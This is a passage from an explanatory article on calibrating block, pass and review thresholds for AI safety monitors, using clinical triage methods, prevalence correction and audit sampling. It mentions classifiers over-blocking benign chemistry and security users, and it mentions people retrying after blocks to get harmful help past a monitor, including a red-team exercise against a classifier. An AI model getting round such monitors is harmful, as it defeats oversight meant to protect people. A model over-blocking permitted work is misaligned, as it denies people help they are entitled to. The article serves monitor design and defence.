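Landsheer describes a variant of the last step that converts the two ratios into the sensitivity and specificity a single cut-off would need to meet both targets, then finds the thresholds as in two-graph ROC. The choice between the variants matters a great deal in the example, although Landsheer considers it unimportant. The conversion gives a required sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99.99%, which puts the block threshold at 3.72. At that threshold, only 70% of blocked exchanges are harmful, because the calculation assumes that blocking catches 90% of harmful exchanges, but it actually catches 24%. An operator should therefore calculate the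 ratios for the zones directly.

In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of target in their Safety-Aware ROC, but count the cases directly. Their software tries every observed score as a cut-off. The "rule-in safe zone" starts at the lowest score for which the positive predictive value of all cases at or above it meets the target. The "rule-out safe zone" ends at the highest score for which the negative predictive value of all cases below it meets the target. People review everything in between. A user can also fix one target and the share of cases sent to review, and the software finds the best value for the other target.

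The predictive values come directly from counts in the labelled set, so they hold only for traffic with the same prevalence. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 mammograms, of which 400 showed cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. They also often set both targets to the same value, such as 95%. That wouldn't work for a monitor when one exchange in a thousand is harmful. A service that passes everything already has a negative predictive value of 99.9%, so a 95% target would put every score in the rule-out zone.

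### A better ROC curve and fewer confident clearances

Researchers commonly summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The monitor in the running example has an area of 0.983. Kim and colleagues compared two commercial mammography systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, the first with an area of 0.928 and the second with 0.882. But when the rule-out zone had to contain no cancers, the second system ruled out 290 of the 1,000 mammograms and the first only 167 (difference 123, 95% confidence interval 87 to 150). At targets below 95%, the first system left fewer cases undecided.

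The reversal is possible because the area depends on all the scores, while a rule-out zone with no cancers ends at the lowest-scoring cancer. One cancer with a very low score barely changes the area but can remove most of the zone. Kim and colleagues also simulated two models that both had an area of 0.960. At the strictest setting, one model's undecided region was about twice as large as the other's. An operator choosing between monitors should therefore compare them at the targets the service will use.

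The comparison gives weaker evidence about how safe either system's rule-out zone is. A zone that ends at the lowest score among 400 cancers contains none of them by construction. If new cancers come from the same population, each has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring lower than all 400. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for such strict targets depend on very few cases.

Demanding no misses also creates a heavy review load. In the running example, an operator who set the pass threshold at the lowest score among 400 labelled harmful exchanges would typically get a threshold near 0.2 and send about 420,000 exchanges a day to review. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues set their software to treat a missed cancer as unacceptable, it cleared no mammograms.

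Kim and colleagues also propose a "gray zone area" to measure the review workload. It multiplies the share of negative cases that the system doesn't clear by the share of positive cases that it doesn't rule in. This is a poor guide to a monitor's workload. In the example, the area is five times as large for the grey-zone thresholds (0.040) as for two-graph ROC (0.008), but two-graph ROC reduces the number of reviews by only 18%. Nearly all reviews are of benign exchanges, so the share of harmful exchanges left unblocked hardly affects the workload. The percentage of cases escalated, which they also report, is more useful.

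### Scores that carry almost no information

*Interval of Uncertainty* (Landsheer, 2016) describes a way to find the test scores that are least useful for distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. These lie around the point where the two groups' score distributions cross, because a score there is equally common in both. The procedure tries intervals around the crossing and calculates sensitivity and specificity using only the cases inside each interval, with the crossing as the cut-off. Guessing would give 50% for both, and the procedure accepts intervals where both are below a chosen limit, by default 55%.

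In the running example, the curves cross at 1.5 and the interval runs from 1.37 to 1.63, almost the same as the two-graph ROC zone at 95%. It has the same weakness, because the service would block every exchange scoring above 1.63 without review, even though an exchange at 1.63 has only a 0.15% chance of being harmful.

The method can also fail to find an interval. Three of the 27 tests Landsheer simulated have the same two curves as the running example and differ from each other only in prevalence. With 1,000 labelled cases, the method found no interval in 12% of samples when half the cases were positive, and in 25% when a tenth were. The curves of a strong test overlap little, so few labelled cases fall near the point where they cross.

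### How many cases stay undecided

Landsheer later compared the first three methods on the same data, which were levels of the blood marker creatine kinase in 75 women who carried the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and 134 who didn't. The target for two-graph ROC was 95%. The grey zone required a probability of at least 95% to rule in and at most 5% to rule out, and the limit for the uncertain interval was 60%.

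| Method | Left undecided | Accuracy among the decided | Correct decisions, as a share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsheer: two-graph ROC | 53% | 0.89 | 42% |
| Landsheer: grey zone | 42% | 0.89 | 51% |
| Landsheer: uncertain interval | 20% | 0.85 | 68% |

A single cut-off that decided every case had an accuracy of 0.83. Leaving a fifth of the women undecided raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and leaving half undecided raised it by six.

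The differences between the methods partly reflect the chosen settings. In Landsheer's earlier study of 380 men with prostate cancer, two-graph ROC with a 90% target left 120 men undecided, and the uncertain interval with its default limit left 143. Accuracy among the remaining men was 0.85 for two-graph ROC and 0.87 for the uncertain interval. Landsheer concluded that for these data the methods differed mainly in how strict their settings were.

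Two-graph ROC also missed its targets in the muscular dystrophy data. Among the women who received a decision, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 86%, against a target of 95% for both. The 95% target limits false positives to 5% of all non-carriers, but 65% of the non-carriers were undecided. Of every 100 non-carriers, 35 received a decision and 5 of those were wrong, so specificity among the decided was 30/35, or 86%. Of every 100 carriers, 69 received a decision and 5 of those were wrong, so sensitivity was 64/69, or 93%.

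In general, if the target is t and the method decides a share d of the positive cases, then

sensitivity among the decided = 1 − (1 − t)/d

This is below t whenever any positive case is undecided, and the same holds for specificity and negative cases. Greiner's group claimed that results outside the intermediate range would meet the target. In Landsheer's simulations with a 90% target, only 9 of the 27 tests met it. All nine were strong tests whose cut-offs were in reverse order in some or all samples. The shortfall is small in the running example (94.8% against a target of 95%) because the monitor decides 96% of cases in each group.

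Predictive values don't have this problem, because the positive predictive value depends only on blocked cases and stays the same however many others the service escalates. The grey zone still missed its targets of 95% and 5% in the muscular dystrophy data, where Landsheer recalculated the actual values as 90% and 7%. A likely cause is that Landsheer had converted the targets to a sensitivity and a specificity.

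Sometimes no cut-off meets the target. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Comparing Methods for Identifying an Intermediate Range of Test Result*, applied the methods to three blood tests in 701 children with suspected serious bacterial infections. They wanted 90% of the children ruled in to be infected and no more than 10% of those ruled out. None of the tests had a lower cut-off that met this target, so the grey zone method ruled out no children and left 71% to 83% undecided. Two-graph ROC with a 90% target found two cut-offs for every test, but left 55% to 64% undecided. An operator who finds no cut-off that meets the target learns that the monitor can't support the policy.

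### The average over a zone and the risk at its edge

The grey zone and the Safety-Aware ROC both set targets for the average over a zone, but the risk at the zone's edge can be very different. With the single cut-off of 3, 27% of all blocked exchanges were harmful, compared with only 8.3% of those right at the cut-off.

The documentation for *greyzone*, a software function that calculates the grey zone, warns that the probability of illness among patients at or above a given score differs strongly from the probability among patients with exactly that score. Its sample data contain 500 patients, half of them ill, with scores from 1 to 5. Of the patients who scored 4 or 5, 82.5% were ill, compared with only 66% of those who scored exactly 4.

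In the running example, the formula for the log-odds, 3s − 11.41, gives the risk at each edge of the grey zone:

| | Average over the zone | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked (above 4.22) | 90% harmful | 78% harmful |
| Passed (below 1.69) | 0.010% harmful | 0.18% harmful |

A borderline blocked exchange is about twice as likely to be benign as the average blocked one, and a borderline passed exchange is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as the average passed one. The second ratio is so large because half of all benign exchanges score below 0, where harm is extremely rare, which lowers the average for passed exchanges.

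This means that extra benign traffic can make a target for the average easier to meet. Suppose the service gains another million exchanges a day, all benign and all with very low scores. The share of passed exchanges that are harmful would fall by about half, so the operator could raise the pass threshold from 1.69 to 2.15 and still meet the target of 1 in 10,000. The number of harmful exchanges passed would then rise from 95 to almost 200 a day. Exchanges scoring between the old and new thresholds would be as dangerous as before, but the service would no longer review them.

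A threshold calculated from costs is the probability of harm for an exchange scoring exactly at the cut-off, not the average probability for all exchanges above it. The cost-based block threshold was 7.8%, which corresponds to a score of 2.98. An operator who instead looked for the score above which 7.8% of exchanges are harmful would wrongly set the cut-off at 2.38, and the service would block about 8,650 benign exchanges a day without review instead of about 1,450.

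Averages do have the advantage of being easier to estimate. In the example, only about 50 exchanges a day score between 4.1 and 4.3, so a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would probably contain none. Shinkins and colleagues found that likelihood ratios jumped up and down from one score to the next when data were sparse. One solution is to fit a smooth calibration curve to all the labelled scores and read the risk at the threshold from the curve. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve, especially at high scores.

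### Choosing a method

The next table shows the results of applying each method's thresholds to one day of traffic, with the same reviewer accuracy and costs as before. The Safety-Aware ROC has no separate row because it gives the same thresholds as the grey-zone method when the targets and prevalence are the same.

| Method | Thresholds | Reviews a day | Harmful share of reviewed cases | Harmful exchanges passed | Benign exchanges blocked without review | Net benefit |
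|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-graph ROC, 95% | 1.36 and 1.65 | 37,700 | 0.1% | 50 | 49,950 | 390 |
| Uncertain interval, 55% | 1.37 and 1.63 | 34,800 | 0.1% | 51 | 51,100 | 382 |
| Grey zone, 90% and 1 in 10,000 | 1.69 and 4.22 | 46,200 | 1.7% | 95 | 12 | 756 |
| Costs | 1.67 and 2.98 | 46,300 | 0.9% | 92 | 1,450 | 784 |

An operator with even rough estimates of the costs should use them, because the cost-based thresholds are chosen to maximize net benefit. Two-graph ROC and the uncertain interval both give a lower net benefit here than the 651 from the single cost-based threshold with no review.

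The grey zone suits an operator who must keep a commitment about outcomes, for example that nine out of ten blocks are justified. The operator needs a good estimate of prevalence and should check the risk at both edges of the zone as well as the averages. The trade-off that the targets imply between missed harm and false blocks is also worth checking. With the reviewer and review cost above, a pass threshold of 1.69 is right if stopping one harmful exchange is worth about 94 false blocks, but a block threshold of 4.22 is right only if it is worth about 1.4. Since no single ratio justifies both thresholds, an operator who keeps them accepts more missed harm in exchange for very few automatic false blocks.

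The grey-zone method also relies heavily on review. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) suggests calculating a test's sensitivity twice, first as if reviewers judged every undecided case correctly and then as if they judged them all wrongly. The results are 90% and 11% with the grey-zone thresholds, but 95% and 91% with two-graph ROC, because the monitor then blocks most harmful exchanges by itself. Relying on review is a concern if reviewers struggle with the same cases as the monitor. In the mammography study, Kim and colleagues report that both the AI systems and the radiologists struggled in the undecided zone, although the radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they often flagged healthy cases as suspicious. An operator with unreliable reviewers should lower the block threshold or find better reviewers before adopting grey-zone targets.

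The Safety-Aware ROC is more informative than the area under the ROC curve for comparing monitors that will do the same job, provided that the labelled set has the same prevalence of harmful exchanges as real traffic or the operator reweights it to match. Two-graph ROC is useful earlier in development, when the test set contains far more harmful exchanges than real traffic and nobody yet knows the prevalence. It shows how much sensitivity the monitor loses at each cut-off, but its cut-offs shouldn't be deployed unchanged. The uncertain interval can help developers improve a monitor, because a new signal would help most with exchanges near the point where the two score distributions cross, where the score doesn't help distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

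## Adjusting for how rare harmful exchanges are

Test sets for monitors, like Hu's half-harmful one, usually contain a much larger share of harmful exchanges than live traffic. This saves labelling work, because a random sample of traffic contains very few harmful exchanges. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, made the same point about wars, which occurred in only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries. Researchers can keep every war, add a small random sample of the peaceful pairs and lose little precision. But an operator who calibrates a monitor on such a set needs to correct the monitor's probabilities before comparing them with a threshold.

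### Correcting the probabilities

Suppose a monitor calibrated on a set where half the exchanges are harmful gives a new exchange a 90% probability of being harmful. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If one in a thousand live exchanges is harmful, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 0.9%.

In general, if π is the prevalence in live traffic and π₀ the prevalence in the test set, then

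corrected log-odds = stated log-odds + log(π/(1 − π)) − log(π₀/(1 − π₀))

If half the test set is harmful but only 0.1% of live exchanges are, the adjustment subtracts 6.91 from the log-odds that each exchange is harmful. King and Zeng make the same adjustment to a fitted regression model by changing its constant term.

Skipping the correction can make using a monitor worse than passing every exchange. In the running example, the cost-based thresholds were probabilities of 0.17% and 7.8%, at scores of 1.67 and 2.98. If the operator applied the same percentages to uncorrected probabilities from a set in which half the exchanges were harmful, the thresholds would fall at scores of −0.63 and 0.68. The service would then block about 250,000 benign exchanges a day without review and escalate another 486,000. Net benefit would be about −2,200, compared with zero for passing everything.

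### One threshold at different prevalences

An operator who sets thresholds directly on the score doesn't need to correct any probabilities, but the consequences of those thresholds still depend on prevalence. Landsheer calculated the effect of prevalence for medical tests in two ways. The first holds sensitivity and specificity at 95% and finds what proportion of patients with each result are ill. The second finds the sensitivity and specificity a test needs so that 95% of patients with a positive result, and only 5% of those with a negative result, are ill.

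| Prevalence | Ill among positives, if both are 95% | Ill among negatives, if both are 95% | Specificity needed for 95% and 5% | Sensitivity needed for 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% | 99.0% | 79% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 53% |

Monitors work at much lower prevalences. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a test with 95% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.995% for 95% of its positive results to be correct.

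The last column shows why a target for passed exchanges has to be well below the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, a test can miss almost half of the ill patients and still meet the 5% target for negative results.

The next table varies the prevalence in the running example, still with a million exchanges a day. The second column keeps the grey-zone block threshold of 4.22, which an operator chose so that 90% of blocked exchanges would be harmful. The other columns show the cost-based thresholds recalculated for each prevalence.

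| Prevalence | Harmful share of exchanges above 4.22 | Cost-based thresholds | Reviews a day | Share of harmful exchanges passed without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.90 and 2.21 | 171,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.67 and 2.98 | 46,300 | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 48% | 2.44 and 3.75 | 7,300 | 29% |

With a block threshold of 4.22, the service blocks about 12 benign exchanges a day in all three cases, but the number of harmful exchanges it blocks falls from about 1,110 to 111 to 11 as prevalence falls. To bring the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful back to 90% at the lowest prevalence, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 5.05, where automatic blocking catches only 2% of harmful exchanges.

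Each tenfold fall in prevalence raises both cost-based thresholds by 0.77. King and Zeng's formula for the best cut-off between two normal distributions implies that this shift is log(10) divided by the distance between the two means, which is 3 here. For a weaker monitor with means 2 apart, the shift would be 1.15, so its operator needs a better estimate of prevalence.

The prevalence estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the operator estimates 0.05% or 0.2%, net benefit is about 770, compared with 784 for a correct estimate. An estimate of 0.01% reduces it to about 650, and an estimate of 1% to about 570.

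### When accuracy changes with prevalence

The correction assumes that the proportions of harmful and benign exchanges may differ between the test set and live traffic, but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift, and *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) gives the standard definition.

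Medical evidence suggests that the assumption often fails. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests, comparing the quarter with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis to the quarter with the lowest. In the highest quarter, the odds that a test detected an ill patient were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it cleared a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. A test with 95% sensitivity and specificity at low prevalence would therefore have a sensitivity of about 96.5% and a specificity of about 90% at high prevalence. The likelihood ratio of a positive result would fall from 19 to 9.6.

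Prevalence probably doesn't cause these differences by itself, since sensitivity depends only on ill patients and specificity only on healthy ones. Murad and colleagues think the differences arise partly because the patients differ. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a general practice, and its ill patients are sicker, which makes their disease easier to detect. Its healthy patients often have symptoms that resemble the disease, which makes them harder to identify as healthy. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* therefore predicts that a test developed in such a clinic will have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in general practice. In its simulations, likelihood ratios changed as much as tenfold.

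The same could happen when a monitor moves from a test set to live traffic. If the harmful examples in the test set are blatant and the benign ones deliberately difficult, the monitor will miss a larger share of harmful exchanges in live traffic than it did in the test, and flag a smaller share of benign ones.

Developers can also create a difference between the two classes by collecting them from different places. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with people without cancer from the whole US population, because the patients also differ in having sought medical care. Similarly, if a developer writes the harmful examples and takes the benign ones from real chats, a monitor may partly learn to distinguish invented text from real text. Its scores will then separate the classes better in the test than in live traffic, and adjusting for prevalence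 cannot correct this.

Correcting for prevalence is sometimes a mistake. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, distinguish populations that differ in how common a condition is from populations that differ in the features that lead to it. Suppose a service adds a chemistry product and receives more chemistry questions, some of them harmful. Overall prevalence rises, but a question with given wording may be no more likely to be harmful than before. A monitor calibrated on the old live traffic would then still give that question the right probability, and correcting for the higher prevalence would make that probability too high.

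Labelling some live exchanges can show which case applies. If the distribution of scores within each class looks the same as before, the operator should apply the correction. If the share of harmful exchanges at each score is the same as before, the operator should leave the probabilities alone. If both have changed, the operator needs to fit a new calibration curve. Flores and colleagues point out that a model only has to be calibrated near the probabilities at which decisions change, so the operator can label mostly exchanges that score near the two thresholds.

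### False positives in different populations

Some benign exchanges are more likely than others to trigger a monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested an early Anthropic system that blocks information about chemical weapons. The system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection, they blocked an additional 3.4%.

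The system dates from January 2025, and larger classifiers in the same study generally flagged fewer of the exam questions. But this system flagged questions from the harder exam at 17 times the rate of questions from the easier one. If it detects harmful requests equally well in both populations, a flagged request is equally likely to be harmful in each only if harmful requests are 17 times as common among people who ask the harder questions.

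*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar pattern for cybersecurity. The probe that flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts also flagged 6.71% of short benign security questions and 11.48% of benign security conversations with several turns. The last figure is imprecise because it probably comes from 61 conversations (all the rates reported for them are multiples of 1/61), which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 22%. Sensitivity also varied, with the probe missing 8.58% of harmful short prompts and 26.25% of harmful conversations with several turns.

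An overall false positive rate can hide such differences. If benign security questions made up 1% of otherwise ordinary traffic, the probe's overall rate would rise only from 0.70% to 0.76%, but the people asking those questions would receive about 9% of all false flags. A growing share of security questions would also change the distribution of benign scores, which the correction assumes stays the same.

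### Estimating the prevalence

All of these adjustments need an estimate of how common harmful exchanges are. Counting blocked exchanges isn't enough, because it leaves out the harm that the monitor misses. User reports are also a poor substitute. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content violating its policies. They found that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

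The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to label a random sample of all exchanges, including those the service passed. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful exchanges, and the standard error is about 32% of the estimate. That is accurate enough for setting thresholds, which perform only slightly worse when the estimate is off by a factor of two.

A random audit is much less informative about misses. With the cost-based thresholds, the service passes about 952,000 exchanges a day, of which 92 are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 passed exchanges would contain one harmful exchange on average and would have a 38% chance of containing none. Even if the audit found none, the operator could rule out only a rate above about 3 harmful exchanges per 10,000 passed, or nearly 290 misses a day.

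An operator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by using the monitor score to choose the sample. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes dividing content into groups by classifier score, labelling a random sample from each group and weighting the results by group size. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the labels come from people.

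Pinterest goes further and gives every item its own chance of selection. The chance rises with the number of views and with a model's risk score, and a small constant keeps it above zero for every item. In the estimate, each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. For a monitor, where each exchange counts once, the formula is

estimated prevalence = Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

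where yᵢ is 1 if sampled exchange i is harmful and 0 if it is benign, and pᵢ is the probability of drawing it. One daily sample also gives estimates for each country or part of the site. Dobi and colleagues warn against making selection depend too strongly on the risk score, because a few items with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

In the running example, the best possible sampling by score would cut the standard error for overall prevalence from 32% to about 10%, as much as having nearly ten times as many labels would. For prevalence among passed exchanges, it would cut the error only from about 100% to about 63%. The score helps less with these because the harmful exchanges that pass are those the monitor scored low. An operator who wants a precise count of misses needs many more labels, or a second monitor that makes different mistakes and can guide the sampling.

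### Errors in the labels

When harm is rare, even very accurate labels can badly distort the estimate. If a labeller recognises a share r of harmful exchanges and wrongly labels a share f of benign ones as harmful, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Dobi and colleagues show that when harmful exchanges are rare, false positives distort the measured prevalence much more than misses do. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, and a reviewer catches 90% of harmful exchanges (r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (f), the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true value. The reviewer in the running example has a specificity of 95%, which is good enough for escalated cases. If the same reviewer labelled a random audit sample, the measured prevalence would be 5.1%, about 50 times too high.

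Solving the equation for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if the operator knows f, the labeller's false positive rate, precisely. With a measured prevalence of 0.19%, the corrected estimate is 0.16% if f is 0.05% but 0.04% if f is 0.15%. To distinguish these values of f, the operator would need to test the labeller on many thousands of exchanges known to be benign.

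It is usually easier to have experts check every positive label. A random audit of 10,000 exchanges would produce only about 19 positive labels, and removing the false ones brings f close to zero. The labeller still misses some harmful exchanges, but in this example that lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model and sends the most influential positives to experts when the measured prevalence moves unexpectedly. The experts typically find that the false positives are borderline content. In such cases the operator may need to clarify the policy as well as correct the label.

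Between audits, the operator can estimate prevalence from the scores of unlabelled traffic. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) stresses that the estimate depends on what the operator assumes has stayed the same. The paper applied several estimation techniques to comments scored by Perspective API, a commercial text classifier, and got a range of estimates for the same platform in the same week. These estimates can show that something has changed, but a new audit is a safer basis for moving the thresholds.

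*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) proposes also reporting an upper bound that the true prevalence has at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding. The bound is useful for stating how much harm might be getting through. It shouldn't replace the central estimate in the threshold calculation, because B already reflects how bad a miss is, and using a deliberately high prevalence would count that concern twice.

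### Separate thresholds for products and groups

Doctors don't assume that every patient has the average risk. Landsheer notes that symptoms and referrals determine who reaches a clinic, so the probability of disease there can be much closer to 50% than to the rate in the general population. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports predictive values from a memory clinic where 279 of 409 patients had Alzheimer's-related pathology. Those values may not hold in other clinics, where the proportion may differ.

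Products can differ in the same way. A tool for professional security testers and a homework assistant will have different shares of harmful exchanges and different kinds of benign ones, so a score of 3 corresponds to a different probability of harm in each. The operator then needs separate score thresholds to apply the same probability thresholds to both. The case for separate score thresholds is strongest when the operator has audited each product and can tell users which rules apply.

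Separate thresholds for groups of people are harder to defend. Suppose 1% of exchanges from one country and 0.1% of those from another are harmful, and the distribution of scores within each class, harmful or benign, is the same in both countries. The cost-based thresholds would automatically block 1.4% of benign exchanges from the first country and 0.15% from the second. Two people could send the same harmless message and be treated differently because of what other people in their countries had done. The policy could also seem justified even if the initial estimate was wrong, because reviewing more exchanges from the first country would uncover more harm there.

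Using the same threshold for everyone can also be unfair. If a monitor gives higher scores to harmless messages in one dialect, a single threshold wrongly blocks more of them. Recalibrating the score for that dialect corrects an error in the monitor, which is different from treating the dialect's speakers as more dangerous.

No choice of thresholds satisfies every idea of fairness. Flores and colleagues note that researchers have shown that calibration is incompatible with other fairness criteria. When prevalence differs between groups and the monitor is imperfect, blocking every group at the same probability of harm generally leads to different rates of false blocks. A reasonable policy is to adjust for differences between products and for errors in the score, but not to use the prevalence of a group that people can't choose to leave. This policy gives up some net benefit, which the operator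 can calculate.

### People who try again

People who want harmful help can change their behaviour after a block and try again, whereas a disease doesn't respond to a diagnostic threshold. A threshold can therefore alter the prevalence and scores that the operator used to set it, so the operator should repeat the audit after any large change.

The miss rate per exchange also understates the risk from people who try repeatedly. In the running example, the cost-based policy with review stops 868 of 1,000 harmful exchanges, so each has a 13% chance of getting through. If a person makes five attempts and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.868⁵, or 51%. Repeated attempts are usually similar, so the outcomes are probably correlated and the true figure is between 13% and 51%, but a more precise estimate requires data from real accounts.

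An operator should therefore also measure what share of the accounts with harmful exchanges got at least one past the monitor. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they invited people to try to defeat an earlier version of their system by obtaining answers to ten forbidden questions. By the stricter of two standards, no single report contained more than five successful answers, but the most successful participant had six across all their reports.

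Counting by account also makes false blocks look more serious. The cost-based policy wrongly blocks 0.38% of benign exchanges, including the reviewer's mistakes. If the errors were independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a day would have a 31% chance of at least one false block each day. But the errors will cluster among people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as chemists and security researchers, so they would see many more false blocks than this figure suggests and most users would see fewer.

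## What clinical triage shows about the undecided group

So far the thresholds have been applied only to invented traffic. Hospitals sort real patients into similar groups, and researchers have followed some of those in the middle group for a year or more. Emergency departments sort people with chest pain by a blood marker of heart damage, and memory clinics use a blood test for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Breast screening programmes have begun to use AI scores to decide how closely or how soon radiologists examine each mammogram.

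### Ruling heart attacks in and out within an hour

Injured heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Some heart attacks show clearly on an electrocardiogram, and for the rest doctors depend largely on troponin. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommends an algorithm with two measurements, one on arrival and one an hour later. Lambrakis, Papendick and colleagues (2021), in *Late Outcomes of the RAPID-TnT Randomized Controlled Trial*, give the rules for a widely used troponin T test, in nanograms per litre:

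- Rule out a heart attack if the first value is below 5 and the symptoms began more than three hours earlier, or if the first value is at most 12 and changes by less than 3 within the hour.
- Rule one in if the first value is at least 52, or if the value changes by 5 or more.
- Observe everyone else and repeat the test.

The second measurement helps separate new damage from old. Kidney disease and chronic heart disease can keep troponin raised for a long time, while a heart attack makes it rise or fall within hours. The algorithm therefore assigns a patient with a steady value of 30 to observation but rules in one whose value rises from 8 to 14.

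Four studies show how the algorithm divides patients. *Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients* (Boeddinghaus, Nestelberger and colleagues, 2023) reports results separately for patients with and without breathlessness, using data from 12 hospitals in five countries. *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone* (Yildirim, Reich and colleagues, 2025) follows patients from an emergency department in Heidelberg. *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay* (Völschow, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a newer version of the test in Hamburg. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* (Zhang, Cao and Ren, 2025) examines records from a hospital in Dongying, China.

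| Study | Patients | Ruled out | Observed | Ruled in | Heart attacks among observed | Heart attacks among ruled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeddinghaus and colleagues, with breathlessness | 2,286 | 56% | 26% | 19% | 18% | 79% |
| Boeddinghaus and colleagues, without | 2,448 | 64% | 22% | 14% | 23% | 87% |
| Yildirim and colleagues | 4,413 | 52% | 22% | 26% | 7% | not reported |
| Völschow and colleagues | 1,415 | 54% | 29% | 17% | 7% | 59% |
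| Zhang and colleagues | 508 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 17% | 82% |

The algorithm rarely rules out a patient who is having a heart attack. Based on the rates that Boeddinghaus and colleagues report, about 7 of the 2,843 patients it ruled out were having one. In Hamburg, 4 of 769 were, and all 4 heart attacks were the type caused by the heart getting less oxygen than it needs, not by a ruptured plaque in an artery.

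Patients ruled out by the one-hour algorithm also had few serious events over longer follow-up. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers* reports that 1 of 646 died or had a heart attack or stroke within 30 days, and 5 did within a year. An older algorithm with measurements three hours apart ruled out 863 patients, of whom 4 had such an event within 30 days and 21 within a year. The difference between the two algorithms became clear only at one year.

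Errors are much more common at the upper end, where 13% to 41% of the patients ruled in had no heart attack. Hospitals can tolerate this because they admit these patients and examine them further, so doctors have a chance to correct the error before treatment.

The observed group contained about a quarter of the heart attacks in the data of Boeddinghaus and colleagues, and 30 of 171 in Hamburg. In the running example, the cost-based thresholds put 40% of harmful exchanges in the indeterminate zone, so a monitor's results depend even more than those of clinical triage on what happens after escalation.

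### Why half the patients in one hospital were undecided

The share of patients placed under observation in Dongying was about twice that in the European studies, probably partly because of the cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues ruled patients in only if the first value was at least 64 or the change was at least 6, and required a change of less than 2 for most rule-outs. Each of these conditions is stricter than the one in the list above, so the zone between rule-in and rule-out is wider.

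The results also varied with patients' medical histories. Among people with known coronary artery disease, the algorithm placed 66% under observation and ruled out only 5%. Among everyone else, it placed 45% under observation and ruled out 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the ESC's 2015 and 2020 cut-offs on the same patients. They report that the 2015 version would have left 63% under observation and the 2020 version 50%. However, the cut-offs they list can't produce the results they report. Their 2015 version rules patients in from a value of 52 and their 2020 version from 64, with the same limit on change, so the 2015 version must rule in at least as many patients. Yet they report that it ruled in 18, compared with 51 under the 2020 version. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is poor evidence about what the ESC's revision achieved.

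The Hamburg study gives a cleaner example of changing cut-offs. Among heart attack patients, the median first reading was 120 on the newer test and 53 on the old one. The newer test's developers therefore set new cut-offs, including 112 instead of 52 for ruling in. With its own cut-offs, each test left a similar share of the same patients undecided, 29% for the new one and 27% for the old. A hospital that installed the new test but kept the old cut-offs would have ruled in many more people. Operators face the same problem when they retrain a monitor, because a score of 3 from the new version may not mean the same probability of harm as a 3 from the old one.

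### What happened to the observed patients

Of the 961 observed patients in Heidelberg, 7.2% turned out to have had a heart attack and 5.1% died within a year. Doctors admitted 52% and sent the rest home. Yildirim and colleagues also examined 589 observed patients from the Hamburg study, of whom 7.6% died within a year. With the newer test, Völschow and colleagues found that 0.9% of ruled-out patients and 12% of ruled-in patients from the same study died within a year.

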